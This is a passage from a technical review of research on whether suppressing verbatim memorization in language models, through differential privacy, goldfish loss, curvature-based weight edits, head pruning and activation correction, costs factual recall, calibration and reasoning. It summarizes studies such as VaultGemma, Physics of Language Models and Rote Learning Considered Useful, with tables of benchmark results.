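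The guarantee compares training with and without a given example:

P(outcome with the example) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome without it) + δ

A small ε means strong privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. An outcome can be anything about the finished model, including its answer to a question.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with 1 billion parameters that had this protection throughout pretraining, with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Suppose only one sequence contains Varga's birthday, and a model trained without that sequence would guess the right day of the year one time in 365. Since e² is about 7.4, a model trained with the sequence can give the right day at most about 2% of the time. The guarantee therefore rules out reliable recall of an atomic fact that appears in only one sequence.

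The guarantee is much weaker for repeated text. The training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee covers each copy separately. By a standard result, the limit for seven copies together is seven times as large, or ε = 14. The factor e^ε is then about 1.2 million, which rules out almost nothing.

The guarantee is also only an upper limit on leakage. *Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned from the same starting point on the same data, with the same ε and δ but different training settings, can leak very different amounts. This is a reason not to infer a model's actual memorization, or its loss of facts, from its privacy parameters alone.

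Sinha and colleagues ran the usual extraction test on VaultGemma with about a million training samples and found no match, even when they allowed edits to 10% of the text. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed some memorization.

### The cost in facts

The protection came with a large drop in benchmark scores. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, which Google trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

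| | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | about 0 | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 25 | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 33 | 46.16 | 49.28 | – |

VaultGemma's score above chance was lower than Gemma 3's by 72% on TriviaQA, 61% on HellaSwag, 42% on ARC-Easy and 20% on SIQA. The gap was largest for factual recall, though the two models differ in more than privacy.

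In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested factual accuracy in longer texts. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. A separate model split the result into individual claims and checked each against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 2 2B, which is larger than VaultGemma but trained on the same mixture of data, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, about the same as VaultGemma, although the articles were written after GPT-2's release.

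Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On articles about recent AI products, its score rose from 32.9% to 37.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. With private fine-tuning, it rose only to 33.8% at ε = 16 and fell to 31.6% at ε = 8. Human annotators checked a sample of 30 topics for the ordinary model and the ε = 16 model, and also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. They often disagreed with the automatic judge about individual claims, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Facts that GPT-J already knew from pretraining seemed to survive private fine-tuning.

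On science articles in this experiment, the private model often had lower perplexity than the ordinary one while making more false claims. The favourable perplexity and loss figures for the goldfish loss, TF-IDF weighting and memorization sinks are therefore weak evidence that those methods preserve facts.

### Whether rare facts suffer most

The guarantee implies that a model must learn the rarest facts less well, and a small experiment supports this. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts of the form "the capital of X is Y", each repeated between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data, for 15 passes. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, it learned only facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of the facts. For the very weak guarantee of ε = 1,311, the paper reports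 two different thresholds, 7 and 30 appearances per pass. A model that started from random weights did worse, and learned nothing at any stricter setting.

These thresholds don't transfer to large models. VaultGemma had a stricter privacy guarantee than any setting in this experiment, yet it still answered some trivia questions. Each update averaged gradients from about 518,000 sequences, which made the noise smaller relative to what the sequences share. The experiment also had only five facts at each frequency.

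The loss extends beyond rare facts. VaultGemma did badly on trivia questions, which mostly concern things that many documents mention. Ramesh and colleagues had expected private models to omit rare facts but keep common ones, and found that the models filled the gaps with false claims. No experiment has sorted VaultGemma's errors by how often the facts occur in its training data, so how much worse the model does on rare facts is unknown.

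The result shows that a method can eliminate measurable recitation while seriously harming factual accuracy. It doesn't apply directly to the goldfish loss, because differential privacy weakens everything the model learns from a passage, whereas a goldfish mask leaves the training effect of most tokens intact.

### Calibration under private training

Classifiers, which choose among a few labels, become more confident when they can't memorize their training examples. *Differentially private training of neural networks with Langevin dynamics* (2021) reported that DP-SGD worsened calibration compared with ordinary training, and proposed a different form of private training as a remedy.

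*A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) confirmed the problem on four text and three image tasks. On the text task QNLI, where a model judges whether a sentence answers a question, private training with ε = 8 lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 85.0% and raised the expected calibration error from 0.028 to 0.149. The models were overconfident. The 2021 remedy gave a higher calibration error than plain DP-SGD on all seven tasks.

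Zhang and colleagues traced much of the miscalibration to gradient clipping. A plausible explanation is that a confident mistake normally produces a large gradient, which reduces the model's confidence, and clipping removes most of that correction. They largely fixed the problem by holding back a tenth of the training data and using it to rescale the finished model's logits. This cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.1 on average and hardly changed accuracy. On QNLI, the better of two versions of the rescaling reduced the error to 0.031.

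Language models seem to behave differently. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning made GPT-J spread its probability over more possible next tokens, and more so at smaller ε. This doesn't necessarily mean its calibration got worse, because a model that has learned less should be less certain. They didn't compare GPT-J's confidence with how often it was right, so their result doesn't show whether privately trained language models are well calibrated about facts.

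Researchers studied the link between noise and hallucination in a toy model, where they knew every true fact. The model learned from 200 samples drawn from 2,000 true statements about who ate what and where, out of 25,000 possible statements. Adding noise to the model's counts steadily raised the share of false statements it generated. Counting some training facts extra times lowered that share modestly. Kalai and Vempala's bound allows a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less, but in this experiment that happened only when the miscalibration favoured facts from the training data.

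### Turning memorization up

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, approached the question from the other side and increased the pressure to memorize. Their loss is a mixture:

L = (1 − α) · L_standard + α · L_sharpened

The sharpened loss divides the logits by 0.1 before turning them into probabilities, which exaggerates the differences between tokens. At α = 0, training uses only the ordinary loss, and at α = 1 it uses only the sharpened loss. For each of five multiple-choice benchmarks, the training data contained repeated copies of 50 questions with their answers, and 950 other questions were held out.

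Accuracy on the inserted questions rose with α for all six models on all five benchmarks, while accuracy on the held-back questions hardly changed. In one test with GPT-2 Small on ARC-Easy, raising α from 0 to 0.6 increased accuracy from 63.5% to 73.2% on inserted questions and from 63.2% to 64.8% on held-back questions. The expected calibration error on ARC-Easy fell slightly, from 0.087 to 0.079. That change may have nothing to do with memorization, because the sharpened loss can lower confidence directly. A model that minimized this loss perfectly would have accurate probabilities only after the division by 0.1, and its ordinary probabilities would be too even.

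Zhang and Emami's paper lists OPT models with 250 million, 13 billion and 27 billion parameters, but Meta released no 250-million or 27-billion version. It did release models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, so the two larger sizes may be missing their decimal points. The hardware is also more consistent with the smaller sizes, since ordinary training of 27 billion parameters with the stated optimizer takes roughly 430 gigabytes of memory, and Zhang and Emami used at most two processors with 80 gigabytes each. Their finding that larger models respond more strongly to α depends on these sizes.

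The accuracy figures also conflict. GPT-2 Small with ordinary training scores 45.8% on held-back ARC questions in one table and 63.2% in another. The paper also interprets a shrinking perplexity gap between held-back and inserted text as stronger memorization, but memorization should widen that gap, as it does in the paper's own loss figures.

Even if every number were right, the experiment could not show that reducing memorization is harmless. Its lowest setting is ordinary training, so no model in it memorizes less than usual. The long-tail theory predicts that a model does worse when it fails to store rare facts. Teaching a model 50 extra answers doesn't test this, because the model can learn them without giving up anything it already knows. Such a decline would also barely change scores on the held-back questions, as with the benchmarks used for the goldfish loss.

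In the same paper, GPT-2 Small's share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 32.4% to 41.7% as α increased from 0 to 0.6. Zhang and Emami attribute the gain to better recall of facts from training. If they are right, and if the relationship continues below α = 0, weaker memorization would make the model less truthful.

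## Whether learning the wording helps a model learn the fact

Whether weaker memorization makes a model less truthful depends on how learning a text's wording relates to learning its facts. Researchers study this mostly with invented facts, because they can then control how often a model reads each fact and in how many wordings. Their models could memorize a text and still fail to answer questions about it, and training on varied text often helped more than further repetition. None of these experiments used the goldfish loss or any other method of suppressing recitation, so applying their results to such methods is an inference.

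### Reciting a biography without being able to use it

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography of each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They tested the models on the same kinds of question about the other half.

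A model with 124 million parameters read one biography per person 540 times and learned to predict the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. It then answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times as large also failed after 1,350 passes. Accuracy rose when the biographies varied:

| What the model read about each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
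| Five wordings, sentences always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the facts from the model's internal activations as it processed a biography. In the model that had seen one biography per person, the classifier for the employer was correct about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the text that came before it, and a question that gives only the person's name doesn't supply that text. The birth date always came right after the name, and the model correctly answered 33% of the questions about it. When the model had seen five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could read nearly all the facts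 before the model had reached any of them.

Even when the training text had some variety, a model that always saw the birth date before the birthplace predicted the birthplace much better once it had seen the date. Similarly, a model that has read "Szeged" only after "was born on 14 March 1962 in" may have linked the town to the date instead of to Ilse Varga.

A single biography per person was enough under two other conditions. When the pretraining data included questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. The second condition added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities. This raised accuracy on people with a single biography from 4.4% to 86.8%. With more realistic biographies written by a language model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding general text instead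 of the celebrity biographies didn't help.

Researchers now often cite these 2023 results as a reason to reword training data. But the near-total failure occurred in small models trained on very uniform text, while real training data include questions and text about celebrities. The celebrity result suggests that ordinary models can retrieve many facts they have read in only one wording. A mask that keeps a model from learning such a fact therefore probably removes knowledge the model could have used.

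### Facts learned by rote

Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They took pretrained models, mainly Qwen2.5-1.5B, and invented 100 facts for each of five relations, such as "mother" and "author". In the first phase, they trained the model on each fact 20 times in a form like "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] is a meaningless token that all facts about mothers share. When they asked about the facts in ordinary English after this phase, the model answered correctly 36% of the time.

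In the second phase, the model trained once on 50 of the facts for each relation, all in the same ordinary wording, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" Accuracy on the other facts rose to 76%. The model had learned what [X] meant and could apply that meaning to facts it had read only in the meaningless form. It could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, although the second phase was in English. All eight models Wu and colleagues tested, with up to 14 billion parameters, improved substantially.

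More repetition in the first phase improved the result, even after the model could recite everything. The model recited the facts about authors perfectly after 6 passes. Continuing to 20 passes raised accuracy on reworded questions after the second phase from 89% to 98%, and the average probability of the right answer from 0.41 to 0.69. After those 20 passes, a second phase with a single fact, repeated eight times, was enough for 76% accuracy.

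The evidence that rote learning helps reasoning is weaker. Wu and colleagues tested whether a model could combine a memorized fact about someone's mother with another fact about where someone studied. Accuracy was 14% without the first phase and after 5, 10 or 15 passes, but 36% after 20. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, accuracy was 16% after both 15 and 20 passes, so the rise to 36% may not reflect better reasoning.

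The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wu and colleagues put only a name and a token for the relation before the answer, so the model had nothing else to link the answer to. In the biographies by Allen-Zhu and Li, the birth date was in a similar position, and the model retrieved it best of all the facts. The Qwen models had also been trained on a great deal of varied text before the experiment, which may have helped them as the celebrity biographies helped the smaller models.

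In both studies, the outcome depends on which cues the model has linked to the answer. Wu and colleagues show that repeating a fact can help even after the model can recite it, but they don't show that learning the phrasing around a fact helps.

### Why variety takes time

Variety also has a drawback, which Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) measured in a much simpler setting in *Facts in Stats*. Each of their training sequences contained 48 filler tokens and a "fact", a pair of tokens inserted at two positions. Ten templates determined the filler's statistics and the pair's positions. Each of 100 facts appeared in one to nine of the templates, and they tested whether a tiny model could complete the pair in the other templates.

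Every model eventually recalled all the facts in familiar templates, but models took longer when each fact appeared in more templates. Recall in new templates depended on how the templates differed. For some kinds of template, models that had seen each fact in very few templates never learned to recall it in new ones, however long they trained. When training was short, a moderate amount of variety worked best. Perfect recall in a familiar context is therefore weak evidence of recall in a new one, and a short experiment can underestimate the benefit of variety.

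Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how models learn facts over the course of training in *How do language models learn facts?* They also used invented biographies, but for each kind of fact they reserved five of the 25 templates for testing, with a different selection for each person. A 44-million-parameter model could therefore do well on the test only by learning the facts in a form that carried over to new sentences.

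Learning had three phases. The model first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace was. Its performance then plateaued, and for a long time it did no better than a model with no information about individuals. Finally, it began to learn who was born where. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. During the plateau, the model was learning to attend to the person's name when predicting a fact. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared.

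They attribute the plateau to how training corrects errors. When a model predicts the wrong town, the correction has to reach the part of the network that processes the name, but most of the correction goes elsewhere until attention connects the two. Token dropping removes this correction whenever it drops the town. If the length of the plateau depends on how many such corrections the model receives, a mask with k = 4 would make the plateau about a third longer. This would match the extra text that goldfish models needed in pretraining, but nobody has measured the mask's effect on the plateau.

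The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, presumably because the model could learn the attention pattern from the frequent ones and then use it for everyone. After the plateau, an even distribution worked better, because the model learned least about the people who appeared least often. Training on a small group first and then adding everyone else gave both advantages.

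As soon as the model began to learn facts about people in its training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people outside the data, though with less confidence than for people in it. If a goldfish model's mask always drops someone's birthplace, that person is partly like someone outside the training data. The goldfish model may therefore name a wrong town with some confidence, which would worsen its calibration as well as its recall.

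Zucchet and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on new people quickly erased knowledge of the old ones. Most of the forgetting happened in the first few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people, and mixing in old biographies only partly prevented it. So if a model knows fewer facts after fine-tuning with a loss that suppresses memorization, the fine-tuning itself may be the cause. A fair comparison needs a second model fine-tuned the same way but with the ordinary loss.

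### Competition for capacity

Learning wording could still harm a model by using up capacity needed for rules or facts. In the workshop paper *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) report such a conflict in very small models. They trained models on sums and differences of the digits 0 to 9, leaving out the four problems that combine 5 and 7. The smallest model, with about 1,500 parameters, solved these four in all 40 attempts. Three larger models, with up to 10.6 million parameters, solved none. On a separate task with 50 capital cities, the smallest model recalled 8.2% of the capitals and the larger models recalled all of them. When the training data contained both tasks, no model solved the four omitted problems.

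Barron and White suggest that small models have to find rules because they can't store every example. Four missing sums are little evidence for this. They also report each model's best score at any point in training and include the missing sums in that score, which favours a model that gets them right only some of the time. When they tested the smallest model on numbers up to 19, it got none of the new additions right and 4.75% of the subtractions, and they acknowledge that it had not learned arithmetic. The experiment gives little reason to expect that suppressing recitation would make a large language model better at finding rules.

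Facts can also compete with one another. *Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) shows that if the training data contain more factual information than a model can hold, the model learns fewer facts than its capacity allows. The shortfall grows if some facts are much more frequent than others. The paper's remedy is to use only the training loss to choose which data to leave out, so that the model sees fewer facts, at more even frequencies. A model trained this way learned more facts about entities than one trained the standard way, and matched a model ten times its size.

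Training on less text can thus leave a model with more facts, but a goldfish mask is a poor way to do this. The mask mainly removes rare facts that appear in only one wording and leaves the well-known ones, so it doesn't make the frequencies of facts more equal. This comparison follows from how the two methods choose what to leave out, and no experiment has tested it.

### Tracing facts in large models

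Observations of larger models suggest that their factual answers depend more on associations between words in a document than on long exact strings. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) compared answers from Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters with the models' 207 billion tokens of training data. They paired related phrases from each question and its answer, and calculated how often a document containing the question phrase also contained the answer phrase. They measured how closely these frequencies followed the probabilities the models gave to the answers.

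For trivia questions, the rank correlation between the models' answers and training frequencies was above 0.35 when measured with three-word phrases. It was below 0.25 for a rival measure based on the longest exact string leading up to each token that also occurred in the training data. The models seem to have relied more on short phrases that occur in the same document, often far apart, than on long runs of text. The correlation for trivia was also stronger in larger models. For translation, the correlation was not significant, and larger models produced more phrase pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

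Wang and colleagues conclude that answering factual questions depends on memorization and that reasoning depends on generalization. The evidence about reasoning is thin, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the mathematical problems. The factual result fits earlier work that *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) reviews, in which models answered more accurately about entities that appeared in more training documents. But counting documents doesn't distinguish ten copies of an article from ten independent accounts, and a hashed mask hides the same tokens in every copy but generally different tokens in each independent account.

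*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (February 2026) comes closer to separating the wording of a fact from the fact itself. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model, given the original article up to where the fact appears, could either supply the fact or answer a question added at the end. It counted as known only if the model could also answer four separate questions, two of them in the reverse direction.

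The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. The gap was larger for rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely viewed pages and could directly recall 63.3% of those. For popular pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

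Rewording the questions made no significant difference, unlike with the small models of 2023. GPT-5 still recalled more of the stored facts when asked in the original direction (82.9%) than in reverse (74%). The original passage also remained a better cue than a separate question, so these models' recall of a fact is still partly tied to the text they learned it from.

These figures may not apply to more obscure facts. Other websites copy and paraphrase Wikipedia, so the training data may contain several versions of a fact even if its Wikipedia page is rarely viewed. Page views are also only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in the data.

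### What suppressing recitation might cost

These results suggest that the goldfish loss does little harm when a fact appears in many wordings. The model can learn the link between a name and a fact from any wording where the loss includes the answer.

If a fact appears in only one wording and the mask doesn't drop the answer, the model trains on the fact as usual and may be able to retrieve it, as the celebrity experiment suggests. If the mask drops the answer, the model has to infer it from other text.

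Token dropping is unlikely to help by forcing the model to link facts to names instead of to the preceding words, because the model still reads the tokens that the mask drops from the loss. When "Szeged" counts in the loss, the model can still predict it from the exact words before it, as in ordinary training.

Hiding words from the model might weaken such links, but the most similar experiment had mixed results. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model that reads in both directions to predict a random 15% of the words, most of them hidden. It answered questions about people's birth dates and fields of study well, but questions about the other facts poorly. It had apparently linked hidden words to their closest neighbours, such as "Bellevue" to its state, "WA". Rewording and reordering the text worked far better, and a developer could combine both with masking.

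Penalties on exact recall carry a different risk. Wu and colleagues found that extra repetition kept improving a model's answers after it could already recite the facts perfectly. Penalizing recitation from that point on could prevent or reverse this gain, particularly for short texts such as register entries, which contain little besides the fact.

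## Whether wording, facts and skills share the same parameters

Penalizing recitation could erase facts if a model stores a text's facts and wording in the same parameters. Researchers test for this in trained models by disabling the parameters that support verbatim recall and checking what else the model can no longer do. If a model that can no longer recite Ilse Varga's biography also fails to name her birthplace, the disabled parameters probably supported both. In experiments so far, general abilities have mostly survived these edits, while factual recall has survived less well, though most studies didn't test it.

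### What removal after training can show

A finished model's parameters reflect one course of training, and another course might have arranged them differently. Memorization sinks, for example, push wording into neurons set aside for it, which ordinary training doesn't do. So even if an edit removes wording and facts together, suppression during training might still separate them. An edit that separates them also doesn't show that suppression during training would. The edit may remove the wording of Varga's biography and spare her birthplace, but only because the model had already learned both, and a mask during training may keep it from learning the birthplace at all.

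Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that research on finished models can't explain why a behaviour developed. Their example is neurons that respond to a single class of input. These turned out to harm performance and to be left over from early training, although they had seemed key to how networks work.

### Removing weight directions that few texts use

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of what else a model loses when its recitation is suppressed. Curvature is how sharply the loss bends upward as the weights move in a given direction. For a single memorized passage, the loss curves sharply in some directions, because a small change to the weights ruins the recitation. But different passages depend on different directions, so when the loss is averaged over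 many texts, it is almost flat in these directions. It stays curved in directions that many texts depend on.

Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature by running about 20 million tokens of training text through OLMo 2 7B. For each weight matrix W in the feedforward layers, they recorded the inputs to the matrix and the gradients of the loss at its output. They then found the main patterns in each: input patterns vⱼ with strengths μⱼ, and gradient patterns uᵢ with strengths λᵢ. Any matrix can be written as a weighted sum of pairs of these patterns:

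W = Σ Cᵢⱼ · uᵢvⱼᵀ, where Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

Each pair is one direction, and its estimated curvature is λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps the highest-curvature pairs that together make up 60% of the total estimated curvature, and sets the other coefficients to zero. Merullo and colleagues applied it to two matrices in each of three layers. They could rank the pairs without a list of memorized passages, but they used such passages to choose the layers.

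They compared the edit with BalancedSubnet, the weight-removal method of Sakarvadia and colleagues. BalancedSubnet does need a list of passages to forget, and it searches for individual weights whose removal raises the loss on those passages but not on other text. The table gives percentages of passages recited or questions answered correctly:

| | Original | Curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
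| Memorized training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Memorized historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| PopQA (facts, closed-book) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA (facts, closed-book) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA with the relevant article | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| Boolean expressions (logic) | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

Across the tasks in each group, the model edited by curvature kept 3–16% of its original score on recitation, 66–74% on arithmetic, 74–86% on closed-book facts, 93–99% on open-book questions, which supply the source text, and 95–106% on logic. On TriviaQA, it lost 13 points when it had to answer from its weights but only 4 when it could read the article, so most of the damage was to recall rather than to question answering in general.

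The arithmetic losses were similarly specific. In one published example, the edited model reasoned through a problem about sheep exactly as the original had, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. The edited model's score on university-level computer science questions stayed at 26%. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model had memorized individual sums or used precise mechanisms that few other texts need.

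Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It changed by a few points at most on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value on who runs a given company. The ranking of relations by frequency is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model with different training data.

### How much overlap the curvature results imply

Part of the gap between recitation and facts comes from how they were tested. A memorized training passage counted as recited only if the model got 48 tokens in a row right. An edited model with a 93% chance of getting each token right, independently of the others, would recite about 3% of the passages. The quotations required only eight tokens, and a success rate of 16% corresponds to about 80% per token. By this rough calculation, the edit reduced accuracy on each recited token about as much as it reduced accuracy on short factual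 answers.

Even so, wording and facts could use different directions. The edit removes directions that few texts use. Varga's birthplace helps the model predict only a handful of texts, and the phrasing of her biography helps it predict only copies of that biography, so the edit could remove both even if the model stored them separately.

BalancedSubnet provides some evidence that wording and facts are stored separately. It nearly ended recitation of the kind of passage listed and lowered the TriviaQA score by only 1.4 points. But on memorized passages it often made the model repeat the word "measure", so the edit may make the model break down when it recognizes such a passage, without erasing what it stored. Its result on a dataset of simple factual relations is also puzzling. The published table gives 74.855 for the original model, 64.390 for the curvature edit and 0.268 for BalancedSubnet.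 Unless the last figure is a misprint, the drop is very large, whether the figure means 0.3% or 27%.

Merullo and colleagues warn that memorized text may resurface after further training, as facts removed by unlearning often do. Both edits also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8 with the curvature edit and to 23.6 with BalancedSubnet.

### Recitation draws on general abilities

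*Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) examined what a model uses while it recites memorized text. The researchers continued training two copies of a Pythia model on the same data, but one copy also saw some new passages repeatedly. The other copy was the control.

The control model had never seen the memorized passages, but it correctly predicted about a quarter of their tokens. For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues copied internal activations from the first model into the control while both processed the same prompt. The control then often produced the next memorized token. In most layers, more than half of these successes persisted when the control's own weights, which came only from general training, computed that layer's output from the copied input. In a few early layers the share was about 30%, which suggests that these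 layers stored part of the passages.

Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim memorization is so intertwined with general language modelling that suppressing it without harm will be very difficult, but their evidence is limited. The copying experiment used a model with 160 million parameters, and the copying almost never made the control produce four memorized tokens in a row. The experiment also shows only that recitation needs general abilities, not that general abilities need whatever is specific to recitation.

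In tests on a model with 125 million parameters, existing unlearning methods damaged the model without fully removing the memorized text. After gradient ascent, the model still reproduced an average of 19 of 50 tokens from the original prompt, and 35 from the most successful of about a thousand variants. Some of the increase comes from picking the best of so many attempts, but the result still shows that testing a single prompt can understate how much text the model retains.

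In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence in much smaller models trained from scratch. They gave about 5% of the training questions random wrong answers, which a model could fit only by memorizing them. One task asked questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When Du and colleagues erased the mentor's identity from the model's activations, the memorized wrong answers became less probable, even though a model doesn't need to work out who the mentor is to recite them. Correct answers to new questions were affected more than the memorized ones.

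The other task was four-digit addition. The model first learned to add and only later memorized wrong answers such as 3536 + 4028 = 6108. Its middle layers often still computed the first digit of the correct sum, but the last layer overrode it. Du and colleagues replaced the activations of the model's feedforward neurons with those from a checkpoint saved before it memorized the wrong answers. The memorized errors largely disappeared, and accuracy on new sums returned to 100%.

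So memorizing the errors relied on addition, but not the reverse. Merullo and colleagues saw something comparable in an image classifier they trained with 10% random labels. Their edit cut the share of random labels it reproduced from 82% to 3.5%, and accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%.

Neither result shows that suppressing memorization would leave facts intact, since atomic facts are as arbitrary as the errors. Du and colleagues could have tested this, because the mentor task included 800 facts about who is related to whom, but they reported the replacement experiment only for addition.

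### Pruning heads and single weights

Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, searched for heads that a model could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text. They didn't use memorized passages in the search. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), switching off 729 of 1,200 heads reduced the number of 32-token continuations that the model recited from 5,540 to 473 and improved perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.1 to 9.2. In Pythia 6.9B, recitation fell from 20,000 passages to 3,500, again with slightly better perplexity.

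The improvement may partly reflect specialization, since the researchers chose the heads and measured perplexity on different parts of the same collection. When they instead chose heads for predicting the last word of a passage, they could switch off fewer, and recitation fell less. Switching off the same number of heads at random reduced recitation by a broadly similar amount but ruined the models' general performance. Recitation seems to break under almost any large disturbance, whether or not the text is still stored in the weights. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro acknowledge that they did not test factual recall.

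A much smaller edit can have the same effect. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each weight's update in a training step on a memorized passage would lower the loss on that passage. They summed these estimates over checkpoints from throughout the training of the Pythia models. In Pythia 1B, setting as few as one in 50,000 weights to zero, starting with the highest-ranked, ended exact recitation of the sampled passages. In models up to this size, disabling a single attention head also ended it.

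Eichin and colleagues used the same small sample of 64 memorized passages to choose the weights and to test the edit. On 64 other passages, the smaller edits raised the loss by less than 0.1. An increase of 0.1 would raise perplexity by about 10%, so the harm could be small but noticeable. They didn't test facts, and they say the effect on other predictions remains unclear. Recitation may also depend on a single head that stores no text. If the head carries the cue from the prompt to the layers that hold the continuation, disabling it blocks recitation but leaves the stored text in place.

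The analysis also helps explain why models memorize some passages only after repetition. For passages that recurred more than five times in the data, training on other text tended to undo what the model had learned, especially in the lower layers, so the model had to relearn it. This happened much less for passages the model had memorized after few exposures. Eichin and colleagues caution that their edits don't show how to prevent memorization during training.

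### Numbers and names

In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) report what happens to numbers and names, which carry many atomic facts, when they correct a model's activations during text generation without changing its weights. To find where corrections are needed, they compare each token's loss with its loss under a reference model, as Rho-1 does, but their reference model has seen less of the text in question.

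Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the 10% of positions where the model had the largest advantage over the reference accounted for 30% to 89% of the total advantage. Zhang and colleagues use the activations at such positions to derive a detector and a correction for one layer. During generation, they apply the correction only where the detector's response exceeds a threshold.

This signal, like the rule behind surprise masking, would flag a harmless public birthday as readily as a private phone number. Zhang and colleagues note that a large advantage at a single position can reflect legitimate learning.

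After correction, Pythia 2.8B recited 7% of test passages exactly, down from 53%, and its perplexity rose by 30%. In a separate test on 505 memorized passages, the corrected model recited 8.5% exactly and scored about 0.32 both for preserving the original numbers and for preserving named entities. A weaker correction preserved more numbers but left more recitation.

These scores don't measure lost knowledge directly. Once a continuation departs from the original, it may mention different people and dates. A model that writes the wrong birthplace in a biography may still give the right one when asked, but a reader of the biography would get false information, as in the example of the Little Rock arsenal under TF-IDF weighting.

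A test on new mathematical problems gives clearer evidence that suppressing recitation can also harm problem solving. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B until it recited the openings of most of its training solutions. Their correction, triggered by a detector, cut recitation of those openings from 99.7% to 53.8%, but it also made the model fail 21.5% of the new problems it had previously solved. The detector fired at least once in every answer, recited or new. When they required it to fire at two consecutive tokens, the model failed only 4.9% of those problems but still recited 84.8% of the openings.

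### Reconciling the results

The studies that report the cleanest separation checked the least:

| | Largest model edited | What the edit changed | What researchers tested afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | 7B | Directions that few texts use, in three layers | Facts, arithmetic, open-book questions, logic, perplexity |
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | 6.9B | 24–61% of attention heads | Perplexity, last-word prediction |
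| Eichin and colleagues | 2.8B | A tiny share of individual weights | Loss on 64 control passages |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7B | Activations in one layer | Perplexity, numbers and names, mathematics |

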